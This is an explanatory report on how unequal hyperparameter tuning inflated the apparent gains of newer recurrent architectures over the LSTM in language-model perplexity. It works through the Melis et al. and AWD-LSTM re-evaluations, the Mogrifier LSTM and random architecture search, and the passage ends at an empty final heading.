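# Baseline tuning and the true size of architectural gains in language-model perplexity

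## What a perplexity score measures and what goes into it

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Researchers rank these models by perplexity, which is computed from the probabilities a model gave to the words that did come next. Lower perplexity is better. For much of the 2010s the leading models were recurrent neural networks, which process a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The most common was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design from 1997. By the end of 2016 newer designs had achieved lower perplexities than any single LSTM, and their designers attributed the improvement to the new architecture, meaning the network's cells, layers and connections.

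*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) and *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) both found that an LSTM beat newer designs when it was trained carefully enough. Part of the reported progress in perplexity had therefore come from training effort rather than architecture.

### From probabilities to perplexity

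Take a text of four words, and suppose a model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.02 just before each one appeared. The loss on a word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, in units called nats. Here the losses are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 3.91, and their average is 2.07. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 7.95. In general, for a text of N words,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

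A score of 7.95 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if picking at random among about eight words. A model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly has a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, as *Analysis of a Class of Stochastic Component-Wise Soft-Clipping Schemes* (2024) notes. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, its perplexity is 10,000, which corresponds to a loss of 9.21 nats per word. The worst prediction in the example supplies nearly half of the total loss, and doubling its probability to 0.04 would cut the perplexity to 6.69.

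Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, a drop of a given size is a larger improvement when it starts from a lower perplexity. Going from 80 to 70 lowers the loss by ln(80/70), or 0.134 nats. Going from 60 to 50 lowers it by 0.182 nats, over a third more. The first drop raises the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct word by about 14%, and the second raises it by 20%. A drop from 60 to 52.5 would be equivalent to the drop from 80 to 70. Papers of the period reported gains in perplexity points, which makes late gains look smaller than they were.

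Models that predict characters are scored in bits per character, which is the average loss in nats divided by ln 2 (*Zoneout*, 2016). A score of 1.27 bits per character equals 0.88 nats, or a perplexity of 2.4 per character.

### The corpora

Three corpora matter in this report. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016), which introduced WikiText-2, gives exact counts for the two word-level corpora. For Enwik8, the split is the usual one.

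| Corpus | Training | Validation | Test | Vocabulary | Unit of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 929,590 words | 73,761 | 82,431 | 10,000 words | perplexity |
| WikiText-2 | 2,088,628 words | 217,646 | 245,569 | 33,278 words | perplexity |
| Enwik8 | 90 million characters | 5 million | 5 million | 205 symbols | bits per character |

Penn Treebank is simplified Wall Street Journal text. The standard version has no capitals or punctuation, and it replaces every number with the letter N and every word outside the 10,000 most frequent with a single "unknown" marker. The words replaced by that marker make up 4.8% of the text. WikiText-2 comes from Wikipedia articles that editors had rated good or featured, and it keeps capitals, punctuation and numbers. Two thirds of its vocabulary ranks below the 10,000 most frequent words, the cutoff used for Penn Treebank. Enwik8 is the first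 100 million bytes of a Wikipedia dump, including markup.

Perplexity scores from different corpora are not comparable. In *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers*, Inan, Khosravi and Socher (2016) trained a medium-sized LSTM on each of two word-level corpora. It scored 77.7 on Penn Treebank and 95.3 on WikiText-2.

Researchers split each corpus into three parts so that they can test a model on text it wasn't fitted to. They train the network's weights on the training set, choose among versions of the model using the validation set, and report the score on the test set. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, advise running on the test set once or very few times, because a researcher who checks it after every change ends up unintentionally tuning to it. The split doesn't limit how often researchers use the validation set, so they can tune one model more than another.

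All three benchmarks are now historical. Their newest entries on the leaderboards in NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, a public list of results, date from 2022. But Jurafsky and Martin still call perplexity the standard metric for large language models.

### Why small corpora make regularization decisive

The LSTM that became the usual baseline on Penn Treebank has 66 million weights, about 71 for every word of training text. A network that large can overfit, meaning it memorizes the training text and does badly on anything new. *An Efficient Hardware-Oriented Dropout Algorithm* (2019) reports a two-layer LSTM whose perplexity stayed low on the training text but reached 757.67 on the test set. The same kind of network scored 88.99 with dropout, which sets a random part of the network's signals to zero at each training step.

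That contrast overstates the benefit of dropout, since a careful researcher would have stopped the first run early or used a smaller network. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014) made the fairer comparison. Its best LSTM without regularization (any technique that keeps a model from memorizing) had only 200 units per layer, because larger ones overfit, and it scored 114.5. Dropout made it possible to use 1,500 units per layer, and the score fell to 78.4. This gain of 0.38 nats required no new cell, and no later step on this benchmark up to 2016 was nearly as large.

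Zaremba and colleagues applied dropout only to the connections that run upward from layer to layer. Fresh noise on the recurrent connections, which run from one word to the next, would build up over a long text and erase the network's memory. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, solved this with variational dropout, which draws the random pattern once per sequence and keeps the same units switched off at every word, including on the recurrent connections. In their experiments, whether a larger model did better depended on regularization. Their large LSTM had a worse perplexity than their medium one without regularization, 127.4 against 121.7, but a better one with variational dropout, 75.0 against 79.7.

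### The LSTM, the RHN and the NAS cell

An LSTM layer keeps two vectors, a memory $c$ and an output $h$. At each word it takes in a vector $x_t$, which represents the current word or comes from the layer below, and computes

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
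$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$. The function σ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f$ sets how much of each entry in the old memory is kept, from none at 0 to all at 1. The input gate $i$ sets how much of the new candidate content $g$ enters the memory. The output gate $o$ sets how much of the memory reaches the next layer and the next time step. Because the memory changes by addition, an entry can last for many words if its forget gate stays near 1 and its input gate near 0.

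*Recurrent Highway Networks* (Zilly, Srivastava and colleagues, 2016) introduces the recurrent highway network (RHN), which does more computation between one word and the next than an LSTM layer, which updates its memory once per word. The RHN passes its memory through a stack of layers, ten in the best model, and a gate in each layer sets how much of the memory to transform and how much to carry through unchanged. The new word enters only at the bottom of the stack. Zilly and colleagues point out that an RHN with a single layer in the stack is essentially a basic variant of the LSTM.

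Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, found the NAS cell by training one network to design the cell of another. Each design is a tree in which every node adds or multiplies its inputs and then applies one of four functions. The search tried 15,000 of about 6 × 10^16 possible designs. They trained each candidate for 35 passes through Penn Treebank and used its validation perplexity to set the reward that guided later designs. The winning cell is more complex than an LSTM, but its first few steps are similar.

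### What can lower a score

A lower test perplexity can come from the architecture, from a training technique that would also work with other architectures, such as variational dropout, or from better hyperparameter values. Hyperparameters are the settings fixed before training starts, such as the learning rate, the dropout rates and the strength of weight decay (a penalty that pulls weights toward zero). Tuning is the search for the values that do best on the validation set.

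Weight tying shows why the distinction matters. A language model has one large matrix that turns words into vectors and another that turns the network's output into a score for each word. Inan and colleagues used a single matrix for both, which cut the test perplexity of their large LSTM from 72.6 to 69.0, or 0.05 nats. Tying works with any of these cells, so it belongs with the techniques, though one could argue that it changes the architecture. The RHN went from 68.5 to 65.4 with tying and some extra tuning, and the NAS cell from 67.9 to 64.0. Each gain is about 0.05 or 0.06 nats. A paper that introduced tying and a new cell together would report an improvement of that size even if the cell did nothing.

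The effects of technique and hyperparameter values are harder to separate. Gal and Ghahramani kept most of Zaremba and colleagues' settings, but they searched for the best dropout rates and added weight decay, which the older model had not used. They then compared their perplexity of 75.0 with the published 78.4. Some of that difference comes from variational dropout and some from the search, but the two scores alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

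### The published record and its baselines

These are the main test scores on Penn Treebank before the middle of 2017, for single models without averaging.

| Model | Source | Weights | Test perplexity | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large LSTM, dropout | Zaremba and colleagues | 66M | 78.4 | 4.36 |
| Large LSTM, variational dropout | Gal and Ghahramani | 66M | 75.0 | 4.32 |
| Large LSTM, variational dropout, tied | Inan and colleagues | 51M | 69.0 | 4.23 |
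| RHN, variational dropout, tied | Zilly and colleagues | 23M | 65.4 | 4.18 |
| NAS cell, tied | Zoph and Le | 25M | 64.0 | 4.16 |
| NAS cell, tied, larger | Zoph and Le | 54M | 62.4 | 4.13 |

The loss falls by 0.23 nats from the top row to the bottom. More than half of that drop, 0.13 nats, occurs by the third row, where the cell is still an LSTM. Compared with that row, the loss is 0.05 nats lower for the RHN and 0.08 to 0.10 nats lower for the NAS cell. But the RHN and the smaller NAS cell have fewer than half as many weights as the tied LSTM.

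Even those remainders are accurate only if the LSTM in the third row was trained as well as its rivals, and there is good reason to doubt that it was. Researchers tune their own model for months while developing it, then often copy the baseline's number from an older paper. Zoph and Le ran a grid search over learning rate, initialization, dropout rates and decay schedule for their winning cell, but took the word-level LSTM scores in their table from earlier publications. They did train their own LSTM for a side experiment on characters, and the new cell beat it only narrowly, by 1.228 bits per character to 1.243.

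The size of the gain also depends on which published baseline is copied. Zilly and colleagues named as their directly comparable baseline a tied LSTM with variational dropout that Ofir Press and Lior Wolf had reported at 73.2. Inan and colleagues' LSTM has the same 51 million weights and uses the same two techniques, but it scored 69.0. The RHN gains 0.11 nats over the first LSTM and half that over the second. The gap between the two LSTMs, which were nearly the same network on paper, is larger than the gap between the better one and the RHN.

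Something similar may have happened in the RHN paper. Its main experiment increased the stack from one layer to ten, and perplexity fell from 90.6 to 65.4. But every depth used the same hyperparameters, and only the best ten-layer model then had its weight decay adjusted further. The one-layer network is close to an LSTM, and LSTMs with variational dropout had already reached 75. Those LSTMs were larger and had two layers, which explains some of the gap, but the 90.6 also looks like the result of using hyperparameters that suited a different network.

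All of this can happen in good faith. Melis and colleagues call the extra tuning of one's own model "nearly unavoidable during model development", and copying a published score avoids retraining the older model. But the error tends to favor the new model, since more tuning usually lowers perplexity and the new model gets more of it. The size of the error is unknown until someone tunes the old model just as thoroughly.

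## The 2017 re-evaluation by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom

Melis and colleagues retrained the LSTM and two newer architectures, the RHN and the NAS cell, under one setup. They gave each model the same number of weights and tuned all three equally thoroughly with the same automatic tuner. The LSTM had the lowest perplexity on both word-level corpora.

### Equal budgets and one tuner

On Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, every network had a budget of either 10 million or 24 million weights, which covered both the word vectors and the recurrent cells. On WikiText-2, a vector of 300 numbers for each word in the vocabulary would use up the whole 10 million, so the tuner also controlled how to divide the budget. One hyperparameter, the input embedding ratio, set the size of the word vectors relative to the cells. Where the vectors were smaller, an extra matrix (a "down-projection") shrank the network's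 output to match them.

The other five hyperparameters were the learning rate, the weight decay and three dropout rates, applied to the input, the recurrent state and the output. LSTMs with more than one layer had a seventh, the dropout rate between layers. The optimizer and batch size stayed fixed.

The tuner was Google Vizier, an internal Google service that Golovin, Solnik and colleagues describe in *Google Vizier* (2017) as a black-box optimizer, meaning that it uses only the settings tried and the resulting scores. Each trial trains a network with one combination of settings and records its validation score. After each round of trials, Vizier fits a Gaussian process to all the results so far. This statistical model predicts a score for any untried combination and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It assumes that similar settings give similar scores, so its predictions are more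 uncertain for settings further from those already tried.

To pick the next trial, Vizier computes the expected improvement of a candidate over the best loss found so far. If the model predicts a loss of μ with standard deviation σ for settings x, then

$$\text{EI}(x) = (f_{\text{best}}-\mu)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{f_{\text{best}}-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best loss so far is 4.10 nats. Candidate A has a predicted loss of 4.09, give or take 0.01, and candidate B one of 4.12, give or take 0.05. The expected improvement is 0.0108 for A and 0.0115 for B. Vizier would try B, even though B will probably turn out worse than the current best, because it has a better chance of a large gain. It finds promising candidates by hill climbing on this formula from random starting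 points, which is cheap because it involves no training. The batched version that Melis and colleagues used proposes several trials at once, so that many networks can train in parallel.

### The reversal

These are the test perplexities for models with 24 million weights, next to the earlier published scores for similar models. The LSTM row gives the best of three depths (one, two and four layers).

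| Model | Penn Treebank, published | Penn Treebank, equally tuned | Drop in loss (nats) | WikiText-2, equally tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 0.17 | 65.9 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 | 0.07 | 69.8 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 0.05 | 75.6 |

In the published results, the RHN beat a comparable LSTM by 3.6 perplexity points, or 0.05 nats of loss. When both were tuned equally, it trailed by 3.9 points, or 0.06 nats. The RHN had also improved, and even the version with 10 million weights scored 63.5, better than the published model with more than twice as many. But the LSTM improved by over three times as much in nats. This is what one would expect if the RHN's designers had already found most of the gains from tuning it, and nobody had done the same for the LSTM.

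The published LSTM in the table, which Inan and colleagues trained, was also a larger network. Melis and colleagues list it at 28 million weights, but it has 51 million. Its two layers of 1,500 units hold 36 million, and the shared word matrix holds 15 million. The correction strengthens Melis and colleagues' result, because their one-layer LSTM reached a perplexity of 59.6 with 10 million weights, which is more than nine points better than the older network with a fifth of the weights.

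The NAS cell trailed the LSTM by 0.02 nats on Penn Treebank and by 0.06 on WikiText-2. Zoph and Le had selected the cell by its validation perplexity on Penn Treebank, so its design may be partly fitted to that corpus.

The Enwik8 models had 27 or 46 million weights. The LSTM and the RHN tied at 1.31 bits per character at the smaller size and 1.30 at the larger, and the NAS cell did worse than both. The tie is weak evidence about the architectures because Melis and colleagues stopped after 14 passes through the data, about a tenth of the training that Zilly and colleagues had given their RHN, and neither network matched that RHN's published 1.27.

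### Ten points from settings alone

Comparisons between architectures are always open to the objection that one was tuned better than the other. Melis and colleagues also ran an experiment that kept the type of network the same. They took the settings that worked best for a one-layer LSTM on Penn Treebank and used them to train the same kind of network on WikiText-2. With 24 million weights, it reached a perplexity of 76.3, compared with 65.9 when they tuned it on WikiText-2 itself, a difference of 0.15 nats. With 10 million weights the difference was larger, 83.2 against 69.1.

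According to Melis and colleagues, earlier papers had also produced their WikiText-2 results with settings carried over from Penn Treebank. An LSTM trained with those settings would have had a slightly higher perplexity than the tuned RHN's 75.6, and a reader would have concluded that the RHN was the better architecture. When the LSTM is tuned on WikiText-2, its perplexity is almost ten points lower than the RHN's.

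The tuning also included a choice about the shape of the network, so not all of the gain comes from regularization. The embedding ratio was among the retuned settings, and changing it moves weights between the word vectors and the cells. This matters more on WikiText-2 because its vocabulary is larger. For some of the shallow LSTMs, including a down-projection lowered perplexity by 10 to 18 points there, compared with 2 to 5 on Penn Treebank.

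### Noise and the cost of the search

A tuner that runs many trials and keeps the best one will sometimes keep a lucky one. To measure this luck, Melis and colleagues retrained their best models from scratch, changing only the random seed. The scores varied by about 0.4 perplexity points on Penn Treebank and 0.5 on WikiText-2. Fixing the seed hardly helped, because parallel hardware adds numbers in an unpredictable order and the rounding errors grow during training. The tuner's best validation scores were about one standard deviation better than the average rerun, so luck had improved them only slightly. They estimated that the limited size of the validation and test sets added another 0.12 to 0.3 points of uncertainty. They concluded that a gap of 1.0 between models trained this way on these corpora is robust.

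The LSTM's lead over the RHN passes that test easily. Its 1.4-point lead over the NAS cell on Penn Treebank also passes, but only with four layers. The one-layer and two-layer LSTMs scored 59.5 and 59.6, about the same as the NAS cell's 59.7. Because the LSTM was tested at three depths and each rival at only one, it is safer to call the LSTM and the NAS cell about equal on Penn Treebank. On WikiText-2, even the worst of the three LSTMs scored 67.6, two points better than the NAS cell.

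Tuning the four-layer LSTM on Penn Treebank took about 1,500 trials. The word-level benchmarks covered 20 combinations of model, depth, budget and corpus, so if the others needed a similar number each, the total was around 30,000 training runs.

A simple grid search would have been worse. Most settings within a band around the best ones, covering about a fifth of each hyperparameter's range, gave perplexities within 3.0 points of the best. A grid with five values per hyperparameter should therefore place at least one combination in that band. Melis and colleagues left out the embedding ratio, because tuning had shown that this model almost always did better without a down-projection. They estimated that a grid over the remaining six would take 6^5, or nearly 8,000, trials, but they had swapped the base and the exponent. Six hyperparameters with five values each make 5^6 = 15,625 combinations,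 about ten times as many trials as the tuner needed. Getting within 3.0 points of the best also isn't good enough to rank these models, since the LSTM and the NAS cell differ by less than 1.5 points.

### How standard was the LSTM?

Melis and colleagues concluded that "standard LSTM architectures, when properly regularised, outperform more recent models." Their LSTM departed from the textbook version in a few ways, however. Skip connections added the outputs of all layers together, which makes deep networks easier to train. The down-projection was available too, though the RHN had the same option. The change with the clearest measured effect was to the gates. In an ordinary LSTM, the forget gate $f$ and the input gate $i$ are independent, so both can be near 1 and the memory can grow with every word. Melis and colleagues capped the input gate:

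$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + \min(1-f_t,\, i_t) \odot g_t$$

The two weights now add up to at most 1, which keeps every entry of the memory between −1 and 1. They also tested the ordinary gates, and a "tied" version in which the input gate is always $1-f_t$. These are the test scores on Penn Treebank:

| Gates | 10M weights, one layer | 24M weights, four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Capped (main results) | 59.6 | 58.3 |
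| Ordinary | 58.9 | 61.3 |
| Tied | 59.6 | 58.0 |

With ordinary gates, the large model was three perplexity points worse. It fell behind the NAS cell, and its lead over the RHN shrank to 0.9, just under the threshold for a robust difference. The loss of 0.05 nats is about as large as the RHN's lead in the published record. Melis and colleagues wrote that LSTMs are "insensitive to these changes", which fits the small model but not the large one. They added that deep LSTMs seem to benefit from a bounded memory.

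Melis, Dyer and Blunsom don't say whether they retuned the hyperparameters for each variant, which affects how much weight the 61.3 deserves. They did enlarge the tied model to fill its budget, and they skipped combinations of changes to save computation, which would hardly have been necessary if each variant took a single training run. Both facts hint at retuning. If they instead reused the settings of the capped model, the ordinary gates were poorly tuned, which is the problem the study was meant to expose, and 61.3 is too pessimistic.

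Either way, the small model supports much of the claim. It had ordinary gates and only one layer, so it could not have benefited from skip connections between layers, and its perplexity of 58.9 is better than that of either rival with 24 million weights. Its lead over the NAS cell, 0.8 points, is within the noise, but its lead over the RHN is 3.3. Zilly and colleagues had also tied the gates of their RHN, partly to stop its memory from growing without bound, so capping the LSTM's input gate gave it a protection that the RHN already had.

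The choice of dropout also affected the ranking. When Melis and colleagues replaced variational dropout with recurrent dropout, the large RHN improved from 62.2 to 61.0, but the four-layer LSTM got worse, from 58.3 to 62.9. A study that used only recurrent dropout could have reported that the RHN was better at this size. With the better dropout method for each model, the LSTM still leads by 2.7 points.

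### The authors' caveats and remedies

Melis and colleagues did not rule out that their setup favored LSTMs, but they thought it more likely that the RHN had gained less because its designers had already tuned it more. Both rivals improved on their published scores, which supports this explanation, since a setup that suited those designs badly would more likely have made them worse. The RHN did have a handicap that they didn't discuss. Theirs updated its memory five times per word, and Zilly and colleagues had found that perplexity kept falling up to ten updates. A deeper RHN might have closed some of the gap, but nobody tested one under these conditions.

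Melis, Dyer and Blunsom offered only modest solutions, mainly their baselines as a reference for later work. In their view, the underlying problem is a trade-off between the reliability of an evaluation and the computation it requires. Designing models that have fewer hyperparameters or are less sensitive to them could ease this trade-off, as could building better tuners. They also suggested "leagues" with a fixed computing budget per model, so that researchers would compare only results obtained with similar amounts of computation. A league wouldn't show how well each architecture can perform, but it would keep researchers from mistaking gains from a larger hyperparameter search for gains from a better design.

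### The Mogrifier LSTM

Two years later Melis used the same approach to test a new architecture of his own. Melis, Kočiský and Blunsom (2019), in *Mogrifier LSTM*, added a step before the usual LSTM computation. In a plain LSTM, the input $x$ and the previous output $h$ don't affect each other until they enter the cell. In the Mogrifier they first take turns rescaling each other:

$$x^{1} = 2\sigma(Q^1 h) \odot x, \qquad h^{2} = 2\sigma(R^2 x^{1}) \odot h$$

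and so on, for five or six rounds in the best models. The matrices $Q$ and $R$ start out small, so each factor begins near 1 and changes little until training gives it a reason to. The idea was that a word's vector should depend on its context before the cell processes it.

The same tuner set the hyperparameters of the Mogrifier and of a plain LSTM of equal size. On Penn Treebank, with 24 million weights, the LSTM had a perplexity of 54.6 and the Mogrifier 51.0. On WikiText-2, with 35 million, they had 60.1 and 56.6. Those gains of 0.07 and 0.06 nats are slightly larger than the RHN's lead in the published record, where the baseline had not been tuned in the same search.

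The Mogrifier had two extra hyperparameters, the number of rounds and the rank of the new matrices (a limit on how many weights they contain), which gave the tuner more chances to find a good configuration. Luck also played a larger part than in 2017. When Melis and his coauthors retrained their best Penn Treebank LSTM, the reruns averaged about 0.7 points worse than the run the tuner had kept. But the 3.6-point gap between the Mogrifier and the plain LSTM is about five times that size, and the plain LSTM had benefited from the same kind of luck. The gap also stayed the same when they changed the optimizer or added normalization.

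In a shorter set of experiments, they tuned the multiplicative LSTM, a related design from 2016, alongside the others. It reached a validation perplexity of 57.8, no better than the plain LSTM's 57.5, while the Mogrifier reached 54.1, so the method did not simply favor new designs. Melis (2022), in *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language*, lowered the Mogrifier's perplexity further, but changed the cell, the overall architecture, the training objective and the optimization together, which makes the gain harder to attribute to any one of them.

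The LSTM baseline also improved between the two studies. The best LSTM with 24 million weights scored 58.3 on Penn Treebank in 2017 and 54.6 in 2019. Among other changes, the newer one trained on longer stretches of text and averaged its weights over the last part of training, a technique similar to one Merity and colleagues used in the other 2017 study. If Melis and his coauthors had copied the 2017 score instead of retraining the LSTM, the Mogrifier's advantage would have appeared to be 7.3 points, or 0.13 nats, about twice what they measured.

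## AWD-LSTM's training techniques, and architectures compared under equal conditions

Melis and colleagues needed an automatic tuner and about 1,500 trials to get the LSTM to a perplexity of 58.3 on Penn Treebank. Merity and colleagues, working independently the same summer, reached 57.3 with settings they found by trial and error. On WikiText-2 the two groups scored nearly the same, at 65.9 and 65.8. Merity and colleagues left the LSTM cell unmodified, with no cap on the input gate and no skip connections. Their gains came from how they trained the network and from using smaller word vectors.

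AWD-LSTM is named after its two main techniques, averaged gradient descent and weight-dropping. It has three layers of up to 1,150 units each. The model has 24 million weights on Penn Treebank and 33 million on WikiText-2, which has a larger vocabulary.

### Weight-dropping

To apply variational dropout to the recurrent connections, a programmer has to intervene inside the cell at every word, which rules out fast standard code such as Nvidia's cuDNN library. Merity and colleagues instead zeroed individual weights, a technique known as DropConnect. Before each training pass they drew a random mask $M$ of zeros and ones for every hidden-to-hidden matrix $U$ and ran the LSTM with

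$$\tilde{U} = M \odot U$$

in place of $U$. Half of the entries were zero. The mask stayed the same for the whole pass, usually about 70 words, as it does in variational dropout. Because the masking was finished before the pass began, cuDNN could process $\tilde{U}$ like any other matrix.

Weight-dropping has an effect similar to variational dropout, but finer. It can cut a unit's link to one forget gate and keep its link to the neighboring input gate, whereas variational dropout switches off the unit for all gates at once.

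### When to start averaging

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts the weights after each small batch of text. With a constant learning rate, it ends up moving around a good solution without settling on it. Averaged SGD returns the mean of the weights from step $T$ to the last step $K$:

$$\bar{w} = \frac{1}{K-T+1}\sum_{i=T}^{K} w_i$$

The mean includes poor weights from early training if averaging starts too early, and training needs many extra steps if it starts too late. The starting step $T$ is normally a hyperparameter to tune. Merity and colleagues replaced it with a rule called non-monotonically triggered averaged SGD (NT-ASGD). They measured validation perplexity after every pass through the corpus and began averaging once the current value was worse than the best one from before the last five checks.

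Suppose that successive checks give 75, 70, 67, 68, 66.0, 66.4, 66.1, 66.3, 66.2, 66.2 and 66.1. The rise at the fourth check has no effect. At the tenth, the rule ignores checks five to nine and compares 66.2 with the best of the first four, which is 67. Because 66.2 is lower, training continues. At the eleventh, the rule compares 66.1 with the best of the first five, which is 66.0. Because 66.1 is higher, averaging begins, six checks after the network's best result.

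This condition is from the version published in 2018. The algorithm in the 2017 preprint had a misprint and compared the current value with the best of the *last* five checks. In the example, that rule would start averaging at the seventh check, the first check where it can apply.

### The rest of the recipe

Merity and colleagues combined these two techniques with several smaller ones:

- Embedding dropout removes a random tenth of the vocabulary for one pass, so that every occurrence of a dropped word disappears from the input.
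- Two activation penalties apply to the last layer's output. One discourages large values, and the other discourages large changes from one word to the next.
- Variable sequence lengths address a waste of data. Training cuts the text into stretches and carries the error signal back only to the start of each one. With fixed stretches of ten words, every tenth word would never have any context to learn from. Varying the length moves the cuts around.
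- Word vectors have 400 numbers instead of matching the 1,150 units of the hidden layers, which saves weights and reduces overfitting.

The model also used weight decay, weight tying, and variational dropout on the connections outside the recurrence. After the main training run, a fine-tuning run started from the resulting weights and restarted the averaging.

### What the ablations measure

To find out how much each component contributed, Merity and colleagues removed or reverted one at a time.

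| Change to AWD-LSTM | Penn Treebank | Increase | WikiText-2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 57.3 | | 65.8 | |
| No weight-dropping | 68.9 | 11.6 | 74.9 | 9.1 |
| Full-sized word vectors | 65.6 | 8.3 | 70.7 | 4.9 |
| Ordinary SGD instead of NT-ASGD | 63.7 | 6.4 | 69.7 | 3.9 |
| No embedding dropout | 62.7 | 5.4 | 68.1 | 2.3 |
| No weight decay | 61.0 | 3.7 | 68.7 | 2.9 |
| No activation penalties | 60.3 | 3.0 | 70.1 | 4.3 |
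| Fixed sequence lengths | 58.9 | 1.6 | 66.2 | 0.4 |
| No fine-tuning run | 58.8 | 1.5 | 66.0 | 0.2 |

The eight Penn Treebank increases in the third column add up to more than the model's total improvement, so they can't be read as a breakdown of it. They sum to 41.5 points, but only 21.1 points separate AWD-LSTM from Zaremba and colleagues' 2014 LSTM at 78.4. The mismatch remains in nats, where the increases sum to 0.68 and the whole improvement is 0.31. It is larger still because part of that improvement came from weight tying, which isn't in the table.

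The sum is too large because the components depend on each other. If a network needs two techniques together to avoid overfitting, removing either one brings the overfitting back, so both ablations measure much of the same benefit. The remaining settings also suit the full model better than the reduced one. For example, Merity and colleagues acknowledge that full-sized word vectors enlarge the network to 43 million weights, and that it might have done better with stronger regularization. An ablation therefore shows how much a component matters when all the others are in place.

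Removing weight-dropping raised AWD-LSTM's perplexity by 11.6 points, leaving it about level with Inan and colleagues' LSTM (69.0) and worse than the published RHN (65.4). But removing it also left the hidden-to-hidden connections with no regularization of their own, and Melis and colleagues got within a point of AWD-LSTM using variational dropout on the recurrent state. So the 11.6 points measure the value of regularizing the recurrence at all, and the advantage of weight-dropping over variational dropout is probably much smaller.

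### Tuning, technique and cell

The claim that LSTMs had only needed better tuning fits Melis and colleagues' result better than Merity and colleagues', though the two 2017 studies are often cited together as evidence for it. Merity and colleagues used weight-dropping, which was new to recurrent language models and which no search over the 2014 LSTM's hyperparameters would have found. Their tuning was also far from complete. While cleaning up their code, they came across better dropout values that lowered perplexity by another 0.5 on both corpora.

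Merity and colleagues used nearly the same settings on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, apart from a higher input dropout rate and a larger batch size on WikiText-2. In Melis and colleagues' experiment, reusing Penn Treebank settings raised the LSTM's perplexity by about ten points, so the size of the increase seems to depend on the training recipe.

Comparing AWD-LSTM with the published RHN and NAS cell reverses the usual bias, because the older cell was trained with newer techniques. Merity and colleagues ran a fairer test of the cell by training a quasi-recurrent neural network (QRNN), which replaces most of the recurrent computation with convolutions over neighboring words, with the same number of weights and almost the same hyperparameters as AWD-LSTM. The QRNN reached a perplexity of 56.7 on Penn Treebank and 65.9 on WikiText-2, and each pass through the data was two to four times faster.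 Replacing the cell changed the loss by 0.01 nats or less, while removing weight-dropping changed it by 0.18 on Penn Treebank and 0.13 on WikiText-2.

The largest single drop in perplexity on WikiText-2 came from adding a neural cache to the finished AWD-LSTM, which required no further training. The cache stores the network's recent hidden states and raises the probability of words that followed similar states earlier in the text. It lowered the AWD-LSTM's perplexity from 65.8 to 52.0, and the QRNN with a cache reached 52.1. A comparison in which only one model has a cache would be off by over 0.2 nats.

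### Searched cells and random ones

By 2018, neural architecture search needed far less compute than when Zoph and Le introduced it. ENAS, introduced that year, reduced the compute by training one set of weights that all candidate cells share, and DARTS chose among cells by gradient descent. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, asked whether such methods found better cells than random selection would.

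They used the same space of designs as DARTS. A cell has eight nodes, and each node takes its input from any earlier node and applies one of four functions, which gives about 2.6 billion combinations. Their simplest method sampled cells at random, trained each for one pass through Penn Treebank, kept the best quarter for four times as long, and repeated this up to 300 passes. A second method sampled cells at random but judged them with shared weights, as ENAS does. These are the test perplexities after full training, for models with 23 or 24 million weights:

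| Model | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 57.3 |
| The same LSTM with hyperparameters tuned automatically | 56.3 |
| ENAS cell, published score | 56.3 |
| ENAS cell, retrained with the DARTS code | 58.6 |
| DARTS cell, published score | 55.7 |
| DARTS, independent rerun | 55.9 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 |
| The same search with other random seeds | 56.5 |

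Random search matched the published cells. Earlier papers had reported a wider gap because their random baselines were weak. One had tried a single random cell and another eight, while Li and Talwalkar's early-stopping search tried over 300 using the same amount of compute as DARTS. Researchers had again undertuned a baseline, in this case a search method. The random cells were also at a slight disadvantage, since Li and Talwalkar trained them with hyperparameters that the DARTS team had tuned for its own cell.

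The best cell in the table beats the tuned LSTM by 0.8 perplexity points, less than the difference between two runs of the search that found it. Zoph and Le's cell had beaten Inan and colleagues' LSTM by 5.0 points at the smaller size.

A change outside the recurrent cell gave a better result. Li and Talwalkar also list an LSTM with a "mixture of softmaxes", which computes several probability distributions over the next word and averages them with learned weights. It reached a perplexity of 54.4 with 22 million parameters, and its loss was 0.03 nats lower than the tuned LSTM's.

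### Transformer modifications under one recipe

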